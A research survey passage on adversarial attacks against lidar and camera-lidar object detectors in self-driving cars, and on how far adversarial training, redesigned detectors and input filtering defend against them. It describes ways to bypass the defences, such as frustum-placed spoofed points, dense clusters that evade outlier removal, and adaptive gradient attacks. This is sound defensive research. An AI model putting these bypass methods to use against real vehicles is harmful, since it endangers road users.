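The table shows each detector's mAP on clean data, then under 10 cm shifts. Zhang and colleagues trained with one-step attacks limited to 5 cm but tested with stronger, 40-step attacks limited to 10 cm.

| Detector | Normal training | Adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 / 49.30 | 65.62 / 84.99 | 70.35 / 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 / 59.67 | 73.19 / 69.71 | 76.61 / 78.42 |
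| PDV | 75.91 / 46.77 | 71.65 / 87.61 | 74.34 / 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 / 56.22 | 72.68 / 83.29 | 74.12 / 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 / 35.37 | 73.31 / 60.53 | 75.23 / 67.48 |
| PointPillar | 67.22 / 4.90 | 64.69 / 47.16 | 65.16 / 44.94 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 / 13.63 | 69.90 / 34.67 | 71.33 / 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 / 10.49 | 70.94 / 38.36 | 72.27 / 35.24 |

The last three rows are the most informative, because gradient attacks work as intended on these detectors. Under attack, the detectors kept 7% to 19% of their mAP after normal training and 50% to 73% after adversarial training, which lowered their clean mAP by 1.6 to 2.5 points. BAFT recovered 0.5 to 1.4 points of clean mAP but lost 2 to 3 points under attack. For these detectors, training on attacks therefore matters much more than which of the two methods is used.

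Even these gains need checking, because a detector can learn to make its gradients less useful to an attacker without becoming much harder to fool. Attacks generated on another network would reveal this, but the comparison doesn't include any.

Training against removed points did not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it improved accuracy under attack less than training against shifted points did. With BAFT, all eight detectors improved on clean data, and their average mAP rose from 72.1 to 74.3. When the attacker removed 2% of the points, the average rose from 45.0 to 51.3. Ordinary adversarial training achieved almost the same average under attack, but it slightly lowered 3DSSD's mAP, from 41.28 to 40.08. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that removing points can eliminate all the evidence for a box, whereas a 10 cm shift leaves a car's shape recognisable.

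Training on added points sharply lowered the scores of the study's only two point-based detectors, both on clean data and under attack. 3DSSD's clean mAP fell from 71.48 to 36.00, and its score under attack fell from 59.23 to 35.96. PointRCNN's clean mAP fell from 72.62 to 36.93, and its score under attack fell from 56.80 to 30.35. BAFT reduced these losses, but both detectors still did worse under attack than they had with normal training. For the other six detectors, ordinary adversarial training raised the average score under attack by about 7 points and lowered the clean average by less than half a point.

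The test with added points was also fairly weak. The scores for the normally trained detectors match those that Zhang and colleagues report when added points can move up to 1 metre. The attack is often weaker at that limit than at shorter ones. For example, 3DSSD scored 59.23 at 1 metre but 45.29 at 10 cm. The benefit of adversarial training might therefore be larger or smaller against added points that stay close to where they do the most harm.

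### Why some scores rise under attack

After ordinary adversarial training, mAP was higher under the shifting attack than on clean data, by 19 points for SECOND, 16 for PDV and nearly 11 for Part-A². With BAFT, all four voxel detectors did better under attack, by 2 to 8 points.

A true worst-case attack could not raise mAP, because the attacker can always leave the point cloud unchanged. This attack is designed to raise the training error rather than to lower mAP directly, so a small rise might be possible, but 19 points is too large for that explanation, and the attack must have failed. The worst-case mAP of the trained SECOND is therefore at most its clean score of 65.62, even though the table reports a higher score under attack.

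The most likely explanation is that the attack revealed where the objects were. Zhang and colleagues computed the shifts from the true boxes in both training and testing, so the direction in which the points move contains information about the objects' locations, including those of objects the detector would miss on clean data. A detector trained on many such clouds may learn to use this information. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) describes the same effect in image classifiers and calls it label leaking. One-step attacks make it more likely because they change the input in a simple, predictable way.

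Two facts count against this interpretation as a full explanation. The test attack used 40 steps, which should make its pattern harder to read than the one in training. PointPillar, 3DSSD and PointRCNN also trained on shifts computed from the true boxes, yet none scored higher under attack.

The reversed gradient may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attacked voxel detectors by moving points in the direction that should lower the error. The normally trained SECOND's score of 49.30 comes from this attack, so they presumably used it on the adversarially trained version too. If adversarial training taught SECOND to cope with points that change voxels, the reversed shifts might then actually lower the error and help the detector find the true boxes.

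Testers could find the source of the extra accuracy by computing the attack from the boxes that the trained detector reports on the clean cloud. Those shifts could not reveal an object that the detector had missed. If SECOND's mAP then fell below 65.62, the extra accuracy must have come from the true boxes. A second run, with the true boxes but without the reversal, would show how much the direction of the shifts contributed.

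### Unseen attacks and bad weather

The KITTI comparison tests each trained detector only on the type of attack it trained on, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on shifted points resists attacks that remove or add points. Results from classifiers suggest that it might not, and that it could even become more vulnerable to them. Hybrid training is a natural next step, but the collapse of 3DSSD and PointRCNN shows that adding another attack to training can do serious harm.

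The evidence also comes from older detectors. Chandorkar and colleagues, who tested newer ones in 2026, think detectors memorise shapes and point densities common in their training data. They recommend adversarial data augmentation for future models but report no results for it. They do not specify which attacks to use, and some researchers prefer to train on physical objects and spoofed traces, which an attacker could actually produce.

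More is known about natural damage to point clouds. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, detectors trained with BAFT did better than normally trained ones on five simulated kinds of corruption. Training the SECOND detector against an attack that removes points raised its mAP by 3.12 points when 32 of the lidar's beams failed, by 3.58 when each object lost half its points, and by only 0.88 in simulated snow. The first two corruptions closely resemble the attack used in training, since they also remove points. Snow adds stray echoes as well, which may be why the training helped less.

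Training directly on simulated bad weather is an alternative. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) paired every clean point cloud with a copy altered by corruptions such as rain, snow, noise and changes in point density. For cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI, this training raised SECOND's average precision on corrupted data from 62.17 to 67.84 but lowered it on clean data from 81.61 to 78.02. PointRCNN gained 3.7 points on corrupted data and lost 0.6 on clean data.

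These gains are larger than BAFT's gain in snow, but the comparison is rough. Han and colleagues tested on the same six kinds of corruption they trained on and scored only cars in these tests. Zhang and colleagues trained on attacks and averaged their scores over three classes.

The order of the training data also affected accuracy. When Han and colleagues sorted the clouds from least to most sensitive to corruption, PointRCNN's average precision was 82.12 on clean data and 67.12 on corrupted data, compared with 79.59 and 64.86 in random order. Nobody appears to have tried this with BAFT, but the result suggests that some of the accuracy lost in robust training is avoidable.

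Training on corrupted data helped much more with nearby cars than with distant ones. On ONCE, another driving dataset, it raised PointRCNN's average precision on corrupted clouds from 49.60 to 64.55 for cars within 30 metres, but only from 7.62 to 7.74 for cars beyond 50 metres, which return few lidar points. SECOND's average precision rose by 17 points at close range and by 4.4 beyond 50 metres.

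## Can detectors be trained against attacks that are physically possible?

Training on simulated rooftop objects cut the success rate of one attack from 77.3% to 10.8% and barely reduced accuracy on clean data. Training on clusters of injected points has been much less effective. The best reported protection against injected points came from redesigning the detector, but a later attack bypassed it.

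### How the training changes

The shifting attacks in the previous section move every point a few centimetres in any direction. A physical attacker can't do this, because a lidar fires along fixed directions and cannot return a point 5 cm to the side of its beam. The attacker would also have to control each of the 120,000 or so echoes separately. An attacker could more realistically place an object in the scene or inject a cluster of false echoes with a laser.

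To train against such attacks, developers need a simulator. Let z be the attacker's choice, such as the shape of an object, and let R(X, z) be the point cloud the lidar would return if the attacker added z to scene X. Training then aims for

min_θ max_z E[ L(f_θ(R(X, z)), G) ]

with the detector f_θ, error L and true boxes G as before. The maximum now stands outside the average, because an attacker who has built an object can't reshape it for every sweep. The same z has to work in all scenes, so this attacker can never do more damage than one who chooses a new z for each cloud.

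Training must teach the detector to report a car that has an adversarial object on its roof, but to ignore an injected cluster of points, which has no ground-truth box. Learning to ignore the cluster is harder, because a real car partly hidden behind another may also return only a few dozen points.

### Objects on a car's roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, looked for a single shape that would hide any car carrying it. They started with a sphere made of 320 triangles and let a search move its corners, up to 70 cm from the centre along each horizontal axis and 50 cm vertically. To find each car's roof, they fitted a car model to its points and took the top 20 cm. They then traced the beams of KITTI's lidar to the object and added the resulting points to the cloud. The search lowered

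Σ −IoU(b*, b) · log(1 − s)

where b* is the car's true box and the sum covers every reported box b that overlaps it by more than 0.1 and has a confidence s above 0.1. All these boxes have to go, because the detector can still report the car if one survives.

The defences were tested on PIXOR, which turns the point cloud into a grid of occupied and empty voxels viewed from above. Gradients can't pass through the conversion to voxels, so the attack used a genetic search instead. An attack counted as successful if the detector had found the car before the attack but no longer reported a box with an IoU above 0.7. It succeeded on 77.3% of cars with PIXOR, 57.5% with PointPillars and 32.3% with PointRCNN.

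The simpler defence put a random closed shape on one car in every training scene. The other was adversarial training, in which Tu, Ren and colleagues saved time by updating the object once per detector update and restarting from a random shape every 30 steps. They then ran a new search against each defended detector, which is a fairer test than reusing old attacks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

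| Object on the roof | Normal training | Random objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bike | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The attack could move the corners of the couch and the other everyday objects by at most 3 cm. Average precision on clean data was 74.37 after normal training, 74.92 after training with random objects and 73.97 after training with adversarial ones.

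Random shapes therefore provided almost all of the benefit. By contrast, Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that random changes to the training data barely helped against shifted points. Random shapes probably helped here because KITTI contains few cars with anything on the roof. Even an unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars, and an unaltered canoe hid 26.9%. Much of the weakness came from unfamiliarity with rooftop objects, which training with almost any such object reduces.

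Training and testing put objects of similar sizes in the same place on the car, so the results give little evidence about objects elsewhere. *OBJVanish* (2025), for example, alters models of pedestrians, alone or together with an object, until lidar detectors miss them. Some of the remaining 10.8% may also be cars that PIXOR detected but located inaccurately. The reliance on simulation is less of a worry, because *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that adversarial objects designed in simulation also work in the real world.

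### Adding a camera

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the rooftop attack to MMF, a detector that combines lidar with a camera. The object had colours as well as a shape. The simulation drew it into both the image and the point cloud and removed the points it would block. On XENITH, a dataset with 77,818 vehicles from North American cities, the object hid 43.15% of the cars that MMF had found and caused a false detection in 11.77% of attempts.

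The attack worked mainly through the camera. An object designed to disturb only the image features hid 42.81% of cars, while one designed to disturb only the lidar features hid 9.52%. The attack hid 23.80% of cars from a detector that used lidar alone. Adding the camera therefore made MMF harder to fool through its lidar but easier to fool overall. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar imbalance in five systems that combine a camera with radar.

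Tu, Li and colleagues kept a single object throughout adversarial training and updated it five times for every update to the detector. They also tried feature denoising, in which blocks added to the image network average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image.

| Training | Cars hidden | Attempts causing a false detection | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43.15% | 11.77% | 84.64 |
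| Adversarial, with feature denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 83.97 |

Adversarial training, even without denoising, lowered the share of hidden cars to 7.83% and reduced clean average precision by about half a point.

The training removed more than nine tenths of the missed cars but only about a third of the false detections. This is partly because a pixel gives a direction but no distance, and MMF attaches image features to whatever lidar points line up with them. Features from the rooftop object can therefore end up on points far behind it, where the detector reports a car. The camera also takes its picture in an instant while the lidar is still turning, so the two are slightly misaligned. Adversarial training doesn't correct these mismatches, and Tu, Li and colleagues think the matching of pixels to points has to improve. Even a random object caused false detections in 4.15% of attempts, so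 the attack doesn't account for all of the 7.53%.

### Bending cars along the beam

An attack that shifts points can also be limited to changes the sensor could record. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) moves points only along the line between the lidar and the object, by up to 30 cm. The number of points stays the same, and the object still hides whatever it hid before.

Their method fills a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 cm apart, and learns one set of arrows that makes a detector miss as many cars as possible, instead of computing a separate shift for every point. To deform a particular car, it stretches the grid to fit, combines the two arrows nearest to each point and keeps only the part of the combined arrow that lies along the beam. Cars facing different ways need different arrows, so Lehner and colleagues sorted the cars into 12 groups by their angle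 to the sensor and learned six sets for each group. During training, they deformed one random object in each scene.

The purpose was to help detectors recognise unusual cars. A PointPillars model trained on KITTI this way scored 77.13 on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, compared with 77.11 without the deformations. Its average precision rose from 40.86 to 44.61 on Waymo, which was not used in training, and from 22.48 to 30.37 on simulated crashed cars of rare types. The arrows came from attacks on PointPillars alone, but they also raised the Waymo score of another detector, Part-A², from 49.76 to 56.08.

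Stronger attacks made worse training data. An older method that shifts points without regard to the sensor hid 99.8% of cars, but PointPillars trained on its output scored 40.54 on Waymo, slightly below the ordinary model. The 3D-VField deformations hid only 63.4%. Allowing shifts of 60 cm raised that to 87.1% but lowered accuracy on KITTI. Lehner and colleagues argue that an attack which nearly always succeeds has made the car unrecognisable, so a detector can learn nothing useful from it.

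These scores show that the detector handles unfamiliar cars better, but they don't measure how it would do against an attacker who learned a new set of arrows for the retrained model, as Tu, Ren and colleagues did with their rooftop shapes.

### Training on injected points

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied attackers who inject a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead of the victim. The injected clusters had up to 200 points and imitated cars mostly hidden behind other objects. A real car that close and in plain view would return far more points, but the detectors still classified the sparse clusters as cars. Attacks with more than 60 points succeeded over 80% of the time on all three systems tested.

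A detector can be trained on such clusters, labelled as background. Sun, Cao and colleagues tested this by making 100 new clusters of 60 points and putting two into every KITTI training cloud, in places where nothing blocked the view. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Accuracy in KITTI's hard category, which includes heavily hidden cars, dropped by more than 10% for both detectors.

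This is a poor trade-off. The proposed explanation is that the detectors became less likely to report any sparse car, real or false, without learning to recognise occlusion. Sixty points can be a car only if something, such as another vehicle, stands in front of it. To tell real cars from false ones, a detector therefore has to check whether anything lies along the beam in front of the points, which is not easy with the voxels and pillars that most detectors use.

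### A detector with a front view

Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore changed the detector. Their design, sequential view fusion (SVF), works in three steps:

1. It arranges the points as an image seen from the lidar. The horizontal angle of a point, divided by the angle between neighbouring laser pulses, gives its column, and the vertical angle gives its row in the same way.
2. A segmentation network estimates from this image how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle.
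3. It attaches this score to the original 3D point and passes the whole cloud to an ordinary detector, such as PointPillars, which draws the boxes.

In the front view, a half-hidden car appears right next to whatever hides it. The points of a real car also form a solid patch, while injected points are scattered among echoes from the background. Two earlier designs also used a front view but merged it with the 3D view inside the network. When Sun, Cao and colleagues rebuilt them on PointPillars, both were as easy to fool as the unmodified detector, because the 3D features dominated the decision. SVF attaches the front-view score to every point, so the detector can't bypass it.

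The attack's success rate fell from more than 95% to less than 4.5% with the largest clusters, and from 80% to 2.3% on average over all cluster sizes. SVF's training data contained no attacks, so the improvement came from its design. The table shows how much SVF reduced average precision for cars on KITTI.

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 86.56 | 76.87 | 72.09 |
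| PointPillars with SVF | 85.93 | 74.12 | 70.19 |
| PointRCNN | 88.80 | 78.58 | 77.64 |
| PointRCNN with SVF | 88.12 | 76.56 | 74.81 |

A loss of 2 to 3 points on moderate cars is about what adversarial training cost against shifted points.

Sun, Cao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which adjusted the clusters to raise their scores in the segmentation network. No cluster's average score reached 0.2, while real vehicles averaged 0.73. But the search was limited, because the attack could only transform each cluster as a whole, not rearrange its points. They acknowledge that SVF has no guarantee, and that an attacker able to inject around 1,500 points could imitate a real car well enough to defeat it.

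### Hiding behind a real car

An attacker doesn't need that many points. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt SVF on PointPillars and repeated the original test. SVF again blocked most false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead. They then placed the points in line with a real car instead of on open road. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region formed by extending a car's outline away from the sensor. With clusters of 10 to 200 points placed 5 to 16 metres behind the real car, 90.3% of these attacks succeeded against SVF.

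The front view is the main weakness here. Seen from the lidar, the injected points line up with a real car, so their position in the image does little to help the segmentation network reject them.

The same trick works on fusion detectors, which combine lidar with a camera. Hallyburton and colleagues found that attacks placing false cars on open road generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the fusion detectors they tested, because the camera image showed no car there. When the false points are in line with a real car, the image does show a car, but not how far away it is. In one example, 20 points placed 7 metres behind a car made a detector move its box to the false position, although the real car had 238 points. For real cars 15 to 40 metres away, some combination of distance and number of points produced a false detection in nearly every case, on all seven lidar and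 fusion detectors in the main test. This result assumes the attacker always chooses the best combination, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

The fusion detectors were publicly available models with ordinary training, and the rebuilt SVF followed the original recipe, so it is unknown whether training on in-line clusters would close the gap. Results with clusters on open road are not encouraging, but a detector might learn to recognize the physical oddity of a car that seems to stand directly behind another and is visible through it.

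### Very little training on spoofing since

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a lidar object detector on recorded or simulated spoofing. The closest result concerns localization, where a vehicle works out its position from the point cloud. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) attacked localization models by hiding important regions of the cloud, and training on 1,000 attacked samples brought performance close to its level before the attack. Localization models don't have to decide whether a sparse cluster is a car, so this result is weak evidence about detectors.

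Adversarial training may not help against some attacks, because they remove the information a detector needs to find a car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a laser that floods the sensor with pulses until the point cloud is close to random noise.

Recent work on spoofing has concentrated on measurement. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated injected and removed points on Waymo and tested nine detectors, none of them trained on spoofing. Detectors with better clean scores tended to withstand removal better but to report more false cars. When a false car of 500 to 1,000 points stood still on the road, CenterPoint reported it 32% of the time, and MSF, a newer detector that combined eight sweeps, reported it 54% of the time. Yet MSF's mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one extra car per scene hardly affects the average.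 A training method judged by mAP alone could therefore look robust even if the detector still reported half of the false cars.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that standard training is partly responsible. To give detectors more examples, developers copy labelled cars from one scene and paste them into another, often in places where the lidar could not have recorded them that way. This resembles an injection attack, except that the detector is trained to report the pasted car. If Sun, Cao and colleagues kept this step when they trained on spoofed clusters, their training examples contradicted each other, which might explain some of the disappointing result.

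The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang, Panse and colleagues added a memory module to one detector to help it judge which parts of a scene should contain points. Removal attacks then succeeded slightly less often, but injection attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings. They take this as a sign that the problem lies in the training data, but they did not train a detector without pasted cars. A simpler explanation is that their false cars are recordings of real ones, which a better detector should be more likely to recognise as cars.

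Leaving out the pasted cars would settle the question but reduce accuracy. In experiments by Lehner and colleagues, training without pasting lowered PointPillars' score on KITTI's moderate cars from 77.11 to 74.14 and its score on Waymo from 40.86 to 37.85. Pasting cars only where the lidar's beams could have reached them might avoid most of that loss.

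## Do outlier removal and simple input changes stop attacks?

Developers can also change the point cloud before it reaches the detector, for example by deleting stray points or rotating the whole scene. This needs no retraining and can undo much of the damage from attacks designed without the defence in mind. But when Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested such simple changes on detectors, almost all of the benefit disappeared once the attacker knew which change to expect.

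### How the filter finds stray points

The most common filter, statistical outlier removal, began as a way to clean up 3D scans. It has two settings, a number of neighbours k and a multiplier α, and works in four steps:

1. For each point i, it measures the distances to the k nearest neighbours and averages them to get dᵢ.
2. It averages dᵢ over the whole cloud to get d̄.
3. It calculates the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values of dᵢ vary.
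4. It keeps point i if dᵢ < d̄ + ασ and deletes it otherwise.

Suppose nine points lie in a row, 10 cm apart, and a tenth lies 50 cm beyond the end of the row. With k = 2, dᵢ is 10 cm for each of the seven points inside the row. It is 15 cm for the two end points, because their two nearest neighbours are 10 and 20 cm away, and 55 cm for the stray point. The average dᵢ is 15.5 cm and the standard deviation is 13.3 cm. With α = 1.1, the cut-off is 15.5 + 1.1 × 13.3 = 30.1 cm, so the filter deletes only the stray point.

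If three false points, 5 cm apart, take the stray point's place, their nearest neighbours are each other, so their values of dᵢ are only 7.5, 5 and 7.5 cm. The cut-off falls to 13.0 cm, so the filter keeps all three false points and deletes the two real points at the ends of the row.

Outlier removal would delete those two real points even if nobody had attacked the row. Its cut-off depends on how the points in each cloud are spaced, so some real points nearly always fall beyond it.

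### Dense false cars and sparse pedestrians

Liu, Yu and Su state that the filter assumes points on a natural shape are spread evenly over its surface, so any outlier must come from an attack. This is roughly true of the computer-made shapes in classifier tests, because researchers sample points evenly from them, but false for a lidar scene, where the gaps between points grow with distance. If a lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points in a row are about 3.5 cm apart on an object 10 metres away and 17 cm apart at 50 metres.

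Suppose most points in a scene are close to the sensor, so that d̄ is 5 cm and σ is 8 cm. With α = 1.1, the cut-off is 13.8 cm. The filter removes a pedestrian 50 metres away whose points are 17 cm apart. If an attacker spreads 200 false points evenly over an area the size of a car's rear, 1.6 by 1.5 metres, the gaps are about 11 cm, so the filter keeps the false car. Zhang, Panse and colleagues note that one spoofing system can inject far more points, up to 4,200, in any shape.

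The same problem arises without an attacker when researchers remove snow and rain from lidar data. *4DenoiseNet* (2022) describes standard outlier removal as unsuited to bad weather because it deletes distant points. *DSOR* (2021) multiplies the filter's cut-off by a constant and by each point's distance from the sensor. With a constant of 0.05 per metre, the cut-off in the example would be 6.9 cm at 10 metres and 34.5 cm at 50 metres. The filter would then keep the pedestrian and remove a false car 10 metres away with 11 cm gaps between its points.

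An attacker could inject about 500 points instead of 200, which would bring the gaps just below 7 cm. Arranging the original 200 in tight groups of three might be enough, since a filter with k = 2 checks only the two nearest neighbours. Adjusting for distance does not fully protect real objects either. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) points out that filters based on neighbours discard single echoes, so they still delete more points at long range. These filters also miss dense fog and drizzle, where the false echoes are close together.

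Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, make a similar argument about attacks on detectors. Their attacker hides a cluster of 250 points in the training data, so that the detector later mistakes a pedestrian or cyclist carrying that cluster for a car. They argue that an attacker can make the cluster dense enough to pass the filter, while filtering removes points from distant pedestrians and cyclists. They add that these filters were designed for single objects, not for scenes of about 100,000 points. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) also argues that simple filtering is not enough, because an attacker can imitate the outline of a real object or keep the false points consistent over time.

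### DUP-Net fills in the gaps

Outlier removal leaves fewer points, so *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) follows it with an upsampler, a network that adds points to a sparse shape. The filter uses k = 2 and α = 1.1. The upsampler outputs 2,048 points, twice as many as in the original object. Its training penalises points that lie off the true surface or bunch together, so it should pull the shape back towards a natural one and fill in missing parts.

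The table shows PointNet's accuracy in their tests when the attacker ignored the defence. Random sampling deletes 500 of each object's 1,024 points.

| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifting points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Adding separate points | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Adding three clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% | not reported | 87.6% |
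| Adding three objects | 2.7% | 92.4% | not reported | 68.4% |
| Removing 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 43.7% |

DUP-Net did best against shifted points, because that attack leaves some of them floating off the object's surface. The upsampler contributed little here, since it reached only 23.9% without the filter. Against removed points, the upsampler scored 48.1% alone but only 43.7% when the filter had first deleted more of the object.

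The added objects are the closest match to a false car, and against them DUP-Net scored 24 points below random sampling. The filter finds few outliers in a compact object, whereas random sampling thins the object along with everything else. The scores for clusters and objects are higher than the accuracy on clean data, so those attacks probably used an easier set of shapes. Scores within a row are still comparable.

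DUP-Net can also lower accuracy more than the attack does. When Zhou and colleagues computed shifted points on PointNet and fed them to DGCNN, DGCNN scored 91.2% without a defence and 40.7% with DUP-Net. They conclude that DUP-Net suits only attacks computed on the classifier it protects. This is a serious drawback, because a developer cannot know in advance which classifier an attacker will compute the attack on.

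Liu, Yu and Su also tried deleting the points with the largest gradients, assuming these were the attacker's. But real points can have large gradients too, and the removal attack on detectors works by deleting them.

### Seven input changes on eight detectors

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested seven changes on the eight KITTI detectors from their attack study:

- flipping the scene
- enlarging it by 2.5%
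- rotating it by 22.5 degrees around the vertical axis
- rounding every coordinate to the nearest centimetre
- adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm
- keeping a random 95% of the points
- denoising, which splits the cloud into 20 clusters and deletes points unusually far from the centre of their cluster

The defences that flipped, enlarged or rotated a cloud then reversed the change on the boxes that the detector reported. The table shows the mAP ratio averaged over the eight detectors. Only the second column of figures is for an attacker who knew about the defence.

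| Input change | Shifting by up to 10 cm | Shifting, defence known | Removing 2% | Adding 164 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 81.9% |
| Flipping | 57.4% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
| Enlarging | 54.1% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 87.6% |
| Rotating | 59.9% | 47.8% | 63.0% | 86.4% |
| Rounding | 48.0% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise | 48.5% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 84.6% |
| Random sampling | 51.7% | 47.5% | 62.0% | 85.1% |
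| Denoising | 47.8% | 44.2% | 60.8% | 83.6% |

Rotation helped most against shifted points when the attacker didn't know about it. Much of the average gain came from PointPillar, whose mAP ratio rose from 7.28% to 59.52%. Enlarging the scene raised PointPillar's ratio to 52.13%, while rounding raised it only to 11.53%.

The pillar grid probably explains the difference. Enlarging the scene by 2.5% shifts a point at a distance of 30 metres by 75 cm, so it lands in another pillar, among partly different neighbours. This changes the small offsets that made PointPillar so fragile. Rounding moves a point by less than 1 cm and leaves most of the attack's pattern in place. Results for the two point-based detectors, which have no grid, support this explanation. Enlarging the scene raised 3DSSD only from 19.07% to 19.38% and PointRCNN from 14.44% to 15.86%.

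None of the input changes helped much against attacks that remove points, because they can't restore the missing points. Random sampling and denoising, which delete more points, made the average slightly worse.

Against added points, denoising raised the average only from 81.89% to 83.59%, the smallest gain of the seven. Four of the eight detectors did worse with it. PointRCNN gained 13 percentage points, but it gained even more from random noise, which deletes nothing, so its improvement is weak evidence that denoising removed the false points.

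This denoising method is also cruder than statistical outlier removal. Splitting 120,000 points into 20 clusters puts an average of 6,000 in each, so a cluster can cover a large part of the scene. A false point next to a car may be far from the car's surface and still well within the limit. Statistical outlier removal compares close neighbours, so it might work better against scattered false points, though it would still let dense groups of them through.

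Random sampling has a simpler weakness at this setting, since keeping 95% of the points also keeps about 156 of the 164 added ones. The tests in *LiDAttack* have the same limitation. Randomly removing up to 1.7% of a cloud, nearly 2,000 points, did not significantly weaken an attack that used a few dozen points at most, but such a removal deletes on average fewer than one of 40 attack points. A different method, voting over many small samples that each omit nearly all the points, can yield a guarantee.

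### What changes when the attacker knows the defence

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. Zhang and colleagues applied this principle to their input changes. A fixed rotation contains no secret, so an attacker can rotate the cloud in the same way, compute the harmful shifts on the rotated cloud and rotate them back. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the shifts stay within the 10 cm limit. Under such an attack, PointPillar's mAP ratio with rotation was 7.66%, barely above the 7.28% it had with no defence.

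Random noise does contain a secret, since the attacker cannot predict the exact values. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attackers can get around this by averaging. They need a change that works for most random draws, not for one particular draw. If t₁ to t_m are m random versions of the defence, the attacker follows the average gradient

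g = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(X′)), G)

with attacked cloud X′, detector f, error L and true boxes G as before. Effects that depend on one draw tend to cancel out, and those common to most draws remain. Zhang and colleagues used this method with each gradient scaled to the same length. It cut PointPillar's mAP ratio with noise from 14.08% to 6.83%, slightly below its score without any defence.

The rotation was always the same 22.5 degrees. A developer could choose a new angle for every sweep, but the attacker could then average over angles. Random rotation could still keep some benefit, because one set of shifts might work less well across very different angles than under 1 cm of noise. Testing random rotation against the averaging attack would show how much benefit remains.

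Outlier removal hinders a gradient attack in another way. It either keeps a point or deletes it, and a tiny movement usually leaves that decision unchanged. The gradient through the decision is therefore zero, or undefined exactly at the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues counted this as an advantage of DUP-Net. But the attacker doesn't need that gradient, as Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, showed with a search that repeats three steps:

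1. Run the filter on the current cloud and note which points survive.
2. Treat that selection as fixed and compute the gradient at the surviving points, through the upsampler and the classifier.
3. Move the points a little in the harmful direction and run the filter again.

The search is therefore guided only by points that pass the filter. The attack worked better when the search included more of the defence. DUP-Net's accuracy was 84.5% against an attack computed on the classifier alone, 74.7% when the attack also included the upsampler, and 0% when it included the filter as well. The complete attack had to move the points about twice as far as the classifier-only attack, but Sun and colleagues found the altered shapes almost impossible to tell apart by eye.

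An attack may not even need that extra movement. Sun and colleagues used projected gradient descent to move each point by at most 0.01, on objects up to 2 units across, and DUP-Net's accuracy was 5.4%. This attack shifts many points slightly, so it creates few outliers. *Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a gradient attack designed specifically against outlier removal.

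### Classifier results since 2025

Some attacks avoid creating outliers even though their search doesn't include the filter. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) adds points very close to the object's surface, where they have near neighbours. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) builds a simple frame around the object and moves the frame's corners. The points inside move smoothly with the frame, so the object bends as a whole.

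Tang and colleagues compared this attack with nine others. On PointNet, outlier removal cut the success rate of 3D-Adv, an older attack that moves points individually, from 100% to 13%, and that of the cage attack from 100% to 68%. The success rate of a third attack, which stretches the surface, fell only from 94% to 87%, though this attack noticeably distorts the object. DUP-Net gave similar results, with success rates of 13%, 52% and 86%, respectively.

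More recent attacks also remain partly effective. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) reports that random sampling, outlier removal, DUP-Net and adversarial training all made attacks on PointNet less successful, to varying degrees.

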